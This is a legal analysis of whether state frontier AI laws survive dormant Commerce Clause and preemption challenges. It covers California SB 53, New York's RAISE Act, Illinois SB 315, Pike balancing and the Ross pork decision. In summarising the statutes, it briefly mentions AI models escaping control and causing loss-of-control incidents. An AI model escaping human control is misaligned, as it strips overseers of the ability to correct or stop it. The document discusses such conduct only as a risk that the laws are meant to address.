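# Commerce Clause and federal preemption challenges to state frontier AI laws

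## The state laws and the constitutional rules they must satisfy

A frontier AI law imposes duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, usually identified by the amount of computation used to train them. California enacted one in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Congress has passed no comprehensive law of its own. Investors, industry groups and some legal scholars argue that a single state may not set the terms for a product that companies develop and sell nationwide and abroad. The Trump administration agrees and has tried to displace state AI laws through Congress, where a 2025 proposal would have imposed a moratorium on enforcing them, and through Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge and discourage them. Defenders of the state laws reply that the Constitution allows considerable variety in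 business regulation and leaves it to Congress to impose uniformity.

Whether state frontier AI laws survive these challenges depends partly on their wording and partly on two constitutional doctrines, the dormant Commerce Clause and preemption, which people often conflate in public debate.

### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024 and convened an expert group to propose an alternative. Legislators narrowed SB 53 too. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the concessions to opponents included removing independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude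 models, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, applies to "frontier models". These are foundation models (trained on broad data, general in their output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computational operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition does not depend on the cost of training. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, found only a handful of models above the compute threshold.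 Such counts are rough because developers seldom publish their training compute.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change,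 with reasons, within 30 days.

California does not dictate what the framework says. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". But once a company publishes its framework, failing to follow it is a violation. The state can therefore penalize a company for departing from its own account of how it builds a model, and nothing in the text makes the penalty depend on where the departure took place.

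Most of the remaining duties require developers to disclose information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The technical document that laboratories already issue with a new model, often called a system card, can serve as the report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury, and may not retaliate against safety staff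 who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, exists in two versions. The legislature passed the original in June 2025. The governor signed it on December 19 after negotiating a rewrite, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rewrite dropped the cost test. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definitions, framework and transparency report almost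 word for word.

New York added its own rule that a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing an ownership disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act and may also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the burden could grow without a new statute.

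Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that California had dropped. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states had in effect created a national compliance standard.

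The three laws share a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They differ on the following points.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe that one occurred |
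| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Ownership disclosure | None | Every two years | Every year |

The California date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), because the statute does not include one.

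Connecticut's frontier AI requirements are narrower. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects whistleblowers at frontier developers "doing business in the state". These protections take effect on October 1, 2026, with penalties of at most $1,000 per violation. The Act uses the same 10^26 threshold but does not require developers to publish a framework.

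### Whether the place of training matters

New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", and any one of those links is enough. If a laboratory in Paris trains a model above the threshold on European computers and then sells access to customers in Manhattan, the model operates partly in New York. Its developer must therefore produce a transparency report, and also a framework if its revenue is high enough. The act also covers a model trained in a New York data center, even if nobody in the state ever uses it. It does not cover models with no connection to New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that it also excludes businesses that merely use or build on other companies' models.

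Once the act covers a model, the developer's duties apply to the model as a whole, not only to its use by New York customers. The developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to" a covered model, and the text does not limit this duty to incidents that hurt someone in New York.

SB 53 has no equivalent clause. It defines deployment as making a model available to "a third party", without requiring the third party to be in California. Read literally, it would require the report even from a foreign laboratory that had never served anyone in California. A court would probably read in some limit, because California courts presume that the state's statutes do not apply outside its borders unless the legislature clearly says so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, falls between the two laws. It ties the disclosure statement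 to activity "in whole or in part in this State" but does not use those words for the framework or the incident reports. Crowell & Moring read all three laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could, in principle, turn New York customers away. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so the developer can no longer exclude users in New York.

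### Preemption needs a federal law; the dormant Commerce Clause does not

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits what states may do, even where Congress has not legislated. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and a company can invoke it without pointing to a federal statute. Congress can lift the limit by authorizing the state laws in question.

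Preemption rests instead on the Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule, when the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room in the field. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them. Congress decides how much state law to displace. Under floor preemption, for instance, a federal minimum standard displaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place.

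A president's policy is not on that list. The Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* is hostile to Executive Order 14365, but the point it emphasizes here is settled doctrine: agencies "do not themselves create preemptive force absent a statutory foundation". Until Congress acts, a preemption challenge to SB 53 must be based on a conflict with an older statute written for another purpose, which is why much of the argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause.

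The state laws make some provision for federal regulation. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, though the Supremacy Clause would ensure that anyway. California and New York also let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

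### Discrimination, burden and extraterritoriality

A dormant Commerce Clause challenge can take three forms, and they differ greatly in strength.

Discrimination is the most serious charge against a state law because courts almost always strike down laws that favor in-state businesses over outsiders. In *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on most waste from other states. A discriminatory law survives only if the state has no other way to serve a legitimate local purpose. Maine met that test in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), when it defended a ban on imported baitfish that could carry parasites into its waters. The frontier AI laws look safe from this charge because their thresholds don't depend on where a company is based, and California's burdens land heavily on California firms. However, New York's act exempts academic research by accredited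 colleges and universities "in New York state" but not by those elsewhere. A challenger could call that a preference on the face of the law, although it can hardly matter much while very large companies are the ones training models at this scale.

The Supreme Court addressed excessive burden in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Bruce Church grew high-quality cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and trucked them loose to its packing plant 31 miles away in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona first, so that buyers would know where they were grown. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000 to handle a crop worth about $700,000. The Court ruled unanimously for the company. It found Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation legitimate, but too slight to justify making a business move work to Arizona that it could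 do more cheaply elsewhere.

That case established Pike balancing. An evenhanded law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "clearly" makes the test favor the state. The Court added that the burden it will tolerate depends on the nature of the local interest and on whether the state could serve that interest as well with less effect on interstate activity.

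Extraterritoriality is the objection that a state is regulating conduct wholly outside its borders. Its strongest support was language in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), where the Court struck down a Connecticut law tying beer prices there to prices in neighboring states. The Court described the test as whether the "practical effect" of a law is to control conduct beyond the state. The pork industry later asked the Court to apply that test literally, which would have threatened many ordinary laws, since any large state's product rules change what out-of-state factories make.

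### The pork case

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned Proposition 12, which California voters adopted in 2018. It forbids the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small for them to lie down, stand up, turn around or stretch their limbs, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost of larger pens would fall first on farmers in other states. Two farm groups sued, conceding that the law did not discriminate and relying on the other two objections. The lower courts dismissed the case on the complaint alone, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

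The Court unanimously rejected the producers' extraterritoriality argument, which proposed an "almost per se" rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, held that *Healy* and the price cases behind it were about protectionism and laid down no such rule. The four justices who dissented in part agreed on this point. The Court still left some limit on state power, distinguishing *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which a plurality had condemned an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Applying SB 53 to a laboratory with no California dealings would come uncomfortably close to that, a problem New York's scope clause avoids.

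The justices divided on two separate questions about Pike balancing, so a 5–4 count does not fully describe the split. They disagreed over whether the complaint alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and over whether judges can weigh an economic burden against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals.

| Justices | Complaint alleged a substantial burden? | Courts can weigh it against moral benefits? | Result favored |
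|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the appeals court |

Five justices therefore thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. The producers still lost because Barrett, who agreed that they had alleged a substantial burden, thought a judge could not weigh a financial burden against California's moral objection to a product. She would have let the claim go forward if the two could be compared.

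Six justices in *Ross* endorsed the weighing that the Pike test requires, so the decision did not end Pike balancing, although advocates for the states sometimes cite it as though it had. Neither Barrett nor the four justices for whom Chief Justice Roberts wrote said they were ready to strike down Proposition 12, though advocates for industry sometimes speak as though four or even five of them were. Roberts would have vacated the judgment and returned the case for the appeals court to decide whether the producers had stated a Pike claim at all. A win on that question would only have allowed the lawsuit to continue.

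The disagreement about burden bears directly on AI. Gorsuch's group saw a shift in business from some out-of-state farmers to others, and held that the Constitution protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their preferred ways of operating. Roberts saw harm to the market itself. Cuts from a single pig go to buyers in many states, so according to the producers, farmers would have to meet California's standard even for meat that was never sold there. A frontier developer that maintains one model for the whole country can plead something similar, and five justices were open to that kind of allegation in 2023. California and New York, however, would be defending their laws as protection against deaths and destroyed property. Barrett's objection to weighing moral judgments does not obviously extend to those interests, so the states cannot count on her vote, which saved Proposition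 12, in an AI case.

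## The case that state frontier AI laws burden interstate and foreign commerce

Four of the justices who ruled against the pork producers in *Ross* thought that farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. They also thought farmers could pass at least part of the cost on to customers. Much of the case against state frontier AI laws is that AI developers lack these options.

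*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this case at length. The firm invests in AI startups, so it stands to gain from light state regulation. Its head of government affairs later welcomed Executive Order 14365, according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*.

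Perault and Ramaswamy would have Congress set the rules for the national market while states punish harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud, discrimination, or chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. They object to state laws about how companies develop models. They wrote in September 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but before the governor signed it and had it rewritten. Their California example was AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, not SB 53. Some of their points therefore need adjusting to fit the current laws.

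### Conduct in other states

The original RAISE Act applied to a model partly based on how much its developer had spent on training, wherever the training took place. Perault and Ramaswamy object that a company wanting to stay under the threshold would have to change how it does business in other states. New York has since dropped the cost test, but the objection also applies to the compute and revenue thresholds, because neither the computation nor the revenue has to come from New York. By itself, this objection is a weak ground for a lawsuit. A threshold determines which companies have duties under the law, and all nine justices in *Ross* refused to hold a law invalid merely because of its practical effects elsewhere.

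A more serious problem is that developers can be responsible for other people's deployments. Suppose a company trains a model in Washington State and has no customers in New York, but another business builds a service on the model and offers it to New Yorkers. The model is now operating in New York, so the developer has to comply with New York's law, possibly even if the model's license forbids use in the state. Chief Justice Roberts and the justices who joined his opinion in *Ross* worried about a similar effect on farmers who did not want to sell in California.

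New York's original act would also have prohibited releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Perault and Ramaswamy feared that New York could use this provision to stop the Washington company from publishing an open-weight model anywhere, which would have let one state decide which models the others may have. But California's SB 53 contains no such ban, and New York's rewritten act takes its main duties from SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that SB 53 requires planning and reporting without making developers liable for downstream harm.

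*Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network, is more guarded. It accepts that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. Its example of a vulnerable law is a hypothetical North Dakota statute, meant to make AI safe, that governs the development of AI applications and not merely their deployment in the state.

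For laws between those extremes, much will probably depend on how far the out-of-state work affects people inside the state, according to the memo. Having an office or doing some business there may not be enough to justify regulating what a company does elsewhere. The memo cites a 2015 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to let the state impose a royalty for artists when their work was resold in other states. But that decision predates *Ross*, and according to the memo, it is too soon to know where courts will now draw the line.

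### Separate products, exit and price

A meat company can send one kind of pork to Los Angeles and another to Chicago. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a developer cannot vary a safety disclosure by state in the same way, since a statement about risks in New York alone would probably violate the act. A company in Seattle or Austin would have to publish an account of practices designed and carried out outside New York. The wording of the laws supports their argument, because the framework and the transparency report cover the model as a whole. It's less clear how heavy this burden is, since a developer only has to write one document for the whole country.

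Open-weight developers have the best argument that they cannot easily avoid a state's law by leaving its market, since users can easily get around even a license that excludes New York. Perault and Ramaswamy anticipate the reply that publishing weights is only a preferred way of doing business, which *Ross* does not protect. They answer that both the Biden and Trump administrations have supported open models, and that a few states could push developers across the country into closed ones.

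Arnold & Porter doubts that this will be enough. The firm warns in its memo that a court might call open release a business choice, and that a developer might have to prove it could not switch to a proprietary or advertising-supported product. Where a company can block users by location, the firm considers a Pike claim "relatively unlikely to succeed". This is a large concession because many leading models run on their developers' own servers.

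Perault and Ramaswamy argue that developers cannot easily pass on the cost of compliance when they offer a product for free, as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and DeepSeek all do with versions of their models. They concede that a judge might treat this as a business choice, but say New York could then end free access to AI for every American. That seems unlikely for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, because they have other income to cover the cost of a compliance team.

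The revenue threshold is a more serious problem for the essay's argument, because the heaviest duties fall only on large companies, which by the essay's own account can absorb the expense. The essay argues that the main victims are "Little Tech", startups that often have no general counsel or head of policy. It cites a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

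The memo concludes that four kinds of law are most open to a Pike claim: those a company can't avoid by leaving the state, those it can't satisfy with separate production, those whose costs it can't pass on, and those that burden out-of-state consumers much more than local ones. That unequal burden on consumers would be hard to prove against a framework that covers the same model everywhere.

Both documents may also concede too much. They treat the passage in *Ross* about farmers' options as a majority opinion, but only four justices joined it. Barrett found the alleged burden substantial despite those options, so a developer might get past this stage even if it could leave New York or separate its products. Perault and Ramaswamy err in the other direction when they write that Roberts's group would have invalidated the pork law, since the group would only have sent the case back.

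To appeal to Barrett and Roberts's group, a challenger would do best to allege harm to the market as a whole. Thierer made one such argument to Congress in September 2025. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he said that AI systems become more effective as more people use them, so rules that divide the market make the product worse for everyone. That would be a good argument against fifty incompatible technical standards, but it is weaker against duties to publish and report, which do not keep any user off a system. Thierer himself advised Congress not to wait for the courts.

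### The value of the safety duties

Pike balancing also requires a court to consider a law's benefits, and Perault and Ramaswamy think New York can show few for its RAISE Act. In their view, the Act consists of procedures that a malicious developer could follow while still selling a dangerous product. They argue that assessing catastrophic risks might make AI less safe by drawing a small company's staff away from routine problems that affect more people, and they compare this to Roberts's concern in *Ross* that California's pig housing rules could harm the pigs. They also argue that technical rules become outdated quickly, citing a 1998 child safety law that still lists fax as a valid way to give consent.

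The essay contradicts itself by claiming that the act contains no provision that strengthens protection against harmful AI while also objecting to its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The first claim fits the amended act better, since most of the remaining requirements concern disclosure. New York made its law less burdensome by removing the ban, but it also lost the law's most direct safety benefit.

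*Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's limits on truck length, is a useful precedent for challengers. Trial evidence had persuaded four justices that the trucks Iowa banned were as safe as those it allowed, so the claimed benefit was illusory. An AI developer would need equally strong evidence that paperwork doesn't prevent disasters, which so far has only been argued. Courts applying the Pike test consider a law's "putative" benefits, so it is harder to win by pointing out that nobody has yet proved the law works.

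### A drug-price case with a similar supply chain

Challengers can also cite a recent victory involving products that reach a state through intermediaries. Minnesota prohibited manufacturers from imposing an "excessive price increase" on generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. The definition included any increase of more than $30 for a 30-day supply. But manufacturers sell these drugs in bulk to national wholesalers and don't control where the drugs end up. Neither the manufacturers in the trade association that sued nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. Minnesota conceded that it would penalize a Colorado manufacturer for selling to a New Jersey distributor at too high a price if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

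In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), an Eighth Circuit panel upheld a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's drug-pricing law. Judge Kobes's opinion for the panel held that *Ross* had left intact the older decisions barring states from controlling prices outside their borders. The panel also rejected Minnesota's argument that courts should now presume nondiscriminatory laws valid. O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* called this one of the first major appellate rulings on extraterritoriality since *Ross*.

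An AI company that licenses its model to a business in another state may have no more control over where the final product goes than a drug manufacturer does.

The court nevertheless held only that a challenger need not show discrimination when a law controls "the price of wholly out-of-state transactions". Kobes did compare the case to *Edgar v. MITE*, which concerned Illinois's regulation of corporate takeovers rather than prices, and that comparison could support a broader reading. A developer could argue that New York likewise regulates transactions outside its borders when its law covers a model that a Washington company licenses to a Texas company. But Minnesota dictated a term of the sale itself, while the frontier AI laws let the two companies agree on any terms and require the developer to publish and report. Even Arnold & Porter calls the use of the decision against laws that don't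 regulate prices "uncertain".

The ruling also does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. The Eighth Circuit refused to reconsider it in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). The litigation ended that November, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered a final judgment in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025) after the parties reached an agreement.

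### Frazier's "obstruction doctrine"

Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, is less hopeful about the ordinary challenge. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, concedes that *Ross* makes arguments from the dormant Commerce Clause less compelling and leaves their future unclear. His paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a different route. On his account the Constitution forbids a state law that does any of three things:

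- closes off access to a national market;
- fragments a subject that needs one national rule;
- hinders a sustained federal initiative.

Frazier finds all three in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough service. Justice Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the state was preventing competition rather than protecting its highways. Washington had decided who could use the roads rather than how they could use them. It had also applied a test of public need that belonged to the federal government, and defeated Congress's purpose in helping to pay for interstate highways.

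Frazier bases the demand for uniformity on *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70, when freight trains often had more than 125. Railroads had to break up long trains to cross the state. Congress had considered the subject and passed nothing, but the Court struck the law down because it found national uniformity "practically indispensable" to an efficient railway system.

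Frazier argues that frontier AI is a subject of the same kind, so Congress's silence does not entitle New York to act. He writes that a developer cannot train models that satisfy New York, California and every other state at once, so the strictest state's rules would govern the whole country. He also applies the market-access part of his doctrine to SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, which would have required audits, risk assessments and a shutdown capability even from developers with only slight links to California. In an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he objected that such laws govern people who have no vote in the state that passes them.

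He is right that the strictest state can set the standard. Illinois's yearly audit may become a national practice because large developers all have users there. The comparison with trains is much weaker. New York copied most of California's requirements, and neither state tells a developer how to train a model, so developers don't have to alter their models from one state to the next.

The obvious objection to the doctrine is that *Buck* is itself a dormant Commerce Clause case, so any weakening of that clause by *Ross* also weakens *Buck*. Frazier raises this objection himself and compares his position to trying to rescue *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a discredited decision against limits on bakers' working hours, by renaming its reasoning. He answers that the Court later repudiated the whole doctrine behind *Lochner*, whereas *Ross* only questioned whether judges can weigh moral preferences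 against economic costs and left the principles of market access and uniformity intact. He adds that his doctrine also draws on the clause protecting the privileges and immunities of citizens and on the guarantee of a republican form of government in every state.

The first half of that answer is reasonable, but it depends on making the obstruction doctrine a branch of the dormant Commerce Clause. *Southern Pacific* and *Kassel* are dormant Commerce Clause decisions too. The other clauses are of little help to AI companies, because the Supreme Court has long held that corporations are not "citizens" under the Privileges and Immunities Clause, and courts have generally refused to decide claims under the Guarantee Clause. Frazier's third category goes further and would let a court strike down a state law for hindering a federal policy that Congress never enacted. He offers the doctrine as a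 starting point for debate and admits that each part rests on a handful of cases.

### Foreign commerce and the demand for "one voice"

Courts have sometimes given states less room to burden foreign trade than trade among the states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a county tax on shipping containers that belonged to Japanese companies, were used only in foreign trade and were already subject to tax in Japan. The Court reasoned in part that the United States must be able to speak "with one voice" in commercial relations with foreign governments.

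*Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) narrowed that principle, which, read broadly, would threaten any state rule that a trading partner disliked. California taxed multinational companies by a formula that started from their worldwide income, and foreign governments protested. The Court upheld the method because Congress had known about it and chosen not to forbid it. The executive branch's statements of disapproval did not change the result because they lacked the force of law. That part of the ruling would make it hard to use the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws as proof that the nation speaks with one voice on the issue.

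Two later cases rested on firmer evidence of federal policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, but a federal statute gave the president control over Burma sanctions. The Court found a conflict with that statute and did not rule on foreign commerce. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Court struck down the law because it interfered with agreements the president had reached with European governments over compensation.

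Nobody appears to have developed these arguments against the frontier AI laws. Perault and Ramaswamy, Arnold & Porter and Frazier all leave them out. A challenge might arise if a company in Hangzhou trained a model above the compute threshold in China and offered it to users in California. According to an analysis published on JD Supra, the state will probably apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI there, wherever they are based. The company would then have to report safety incidents to a state agency and, if its corporate group's revenue were high enough, publicly describe how it protects unreleased model weights.

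A challenger could argue that California was demanding sensitive information from a Chinese company about a technology central to American policy toward China. The Chinese government might forbid the disclosure or demand similar information from American laboratories. *Garamendi* would be the best precedent, because it also involved a California disclosure law and business done abroad.

California would have a good reply because SB 53 imposes the same duties on a company in Hangzhou as on one in San Francisco, while the insurance law in *Garamendi* effectively singled out European policies from one period. The state could also point out that the United States has no federal statute or international agreement on frontier model safety comparable to those in *Crosby* and *Garamendi*.

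Montana's attempt to ban TikTok is an example of a less neutral law. The ban would have ended if TikTok's owner sold the app to a company from a country not on a list of foreign adversaries. A federal judge blocked the ban in the *Montana TikTok Ban Preliminary Injunction Opinion* (2023), faulting the state for targeting one company because of its connection to a particular country. According to Conley's *TikTok v. Montana* (2024), the judge also found that the law probably discriminated against foreign commerce on its face, although the parties had given that argument little attention. The trade group NetChoice (2024) argued on appeal that the ban violated the Commerce Clause and intruded on foreign affairs.

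Deeks and Eichensehr (2025), in *Federalism and the New National Security*, propose three questions to help courts separate the two kinds of law: whether the state is exercising a traditional responsibility such as protecting its residents, whether the law has a credible link to that purpose, and whether it is geographically neutral where the danger could come from any country. SB 53 does well on all three. A state law forbidding residents to use one Chinese company's model would do much worse. Deeks and Eichensehr also warn judges against broad foreign-affairs rulings where the state law doesn't conflict with a federal enactment, because such rulings could prevent states from protecting their residents in other ways.

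The challenge would be stronger if California applied SB 53 to a Chinese laboratory with no users in the state, which the statute's literal wording allows. It would also be stronger if the United States and China agreed on their own reporting system for frontier models. In *Garamendi*, the president's agreements displaced state law without a new statute from Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court later tied that power to the long practice of settling claims between countries, so an agreement on AI safety might not have the same effect.

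## The case for the state laws and the points in dispute

Defenders of the state laws can rely on existing doctrine. They argue that the laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike and concern safety, and that legislatures should weigh the costs against the benefits. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), made this case twice in late 2025. In November, after a draft of President Trump's executive order leaked, Bullock called the Commerce Clause argument "legally meritless" in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025). The next month, in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), he softened this to "legally dubious" but still expected the frontier AI laws to survive.

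Bullock points out that Arizona's only interest in *Pike* was its growers' reputation, and that the Court distinguished the case from "state legislation in the field of safety". Perault and Ramaswamy say the RAISE Act would do little for safety. Bullock answers that New York's legislature evidently disagreed and that a federal court is unlikely to overrule that judgment.

A safety purpose doesn't make a state law immune from Commerce Clause challenges, however. Arizona and Iowa defended their respective limits on train and truck length as safety measures, and both lost. Bullock reads *Ross* too broadly when he says that state laws generally stand unless they purposely discriminate, because six justices preserved *Pike* balancing. Still, even the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a critic of state patchworks, concedes that *Ross* signals "a significant retreat" by the courts.

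The states may have a further advantage in the lower courts. When no opinion wins a majority, lower courts follow the narrowest ground among the justices who voted for the result. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argue that this makes the four-justice opinion on the pork farmers' options controlling. They read it to mean that the cost of changing a company's preferred way of operating is not a burden that counts under *Pike*. A trial judge who agreed would probably dismiss much of a developer's case, even though five justices thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden. The Supreme Court itself could count the votes differently.

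The Justice Department might also face an obstacle that a company would not. Bernard Bell argues in *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy ─ Part II* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that the department may sue over discriminatory state laws but should leave Pike claims and complaints about conflicting rules to Congress. He writes that judges would defer more to a president's view of the national interest than to a company's, which would tilt a test meant to favor the states against them.

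Bell concludes in *Part III* of the series that courts should dismiss such suits as political questions, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. He admits that this is an odd use of the doctrine, because it ordinarily stops everyone from litigating an issue and he would still let private parties sue. So even if courts adopted his view, an AI company could bring the claims that the government could not. He also allows that foreign commerce might be different because of the president's role in foreign affairs.

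### Whether a developer can comply in one state alone

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal district court struck down a New York law against sending minors harmful sexual material online. The judge believed that websites could not feasibly block users in a particular state, so New York was setting the rules for everyone on the internet.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this premise is out of date because companies can now locate users and adjust their products state by state. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. But *Paxton* was a First Amendment case. The Court said that the internet had changed since its early decisions about it, but the essay itself lists the tools, such as geolocation and feature toggling, and applies the point to the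 Commerce Clause.

A 2014 Ninth Circuit decision is better authority for California. Disability advocates wanted CNN to caption its online videos under California law, and CNN objected that it ran a single national website. The court found that CNN could turn captions on for California visitors without changing the rest of the site. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) build on that case in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, arguing that states have more room to regulate online services now that geolocation is cheap and fairly reliable, as long as the law requires only reasonable efforts to locate users.

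That condition matters for open-weight models. A developer can block downloads from New York addresses, but it cannot stop someone in Ohio from passing a copy to a friend in Buffalo. The frontier AI laws do not include an explicit defense for a developer that made a reasonable effort to keep its model out of the state. A court could supply one by holding that a model doesn't "operate" in New York merely because a third party brought it there. The court would then resolve much of the open-weight objection without having to strike down the act.

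Blocking users helps even less with company-wide safety documents, because it lets a company leave New York but not comply only there. CNN could caption videos just for Californians, but a laboratory cannot limit protection of its model weights from theft to one state's residents. The Harvard essay does not discuss this difference.

But state law often affects a company's practices nationwide. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh observes that companies often adopt one contract, label or privacy policy that satisfies the most demanding state. After *Ross*, a developer cannot defeat a state law merely by showing that it has only one set of safety practices. It would have to show how much the state's requirements changed those practices.

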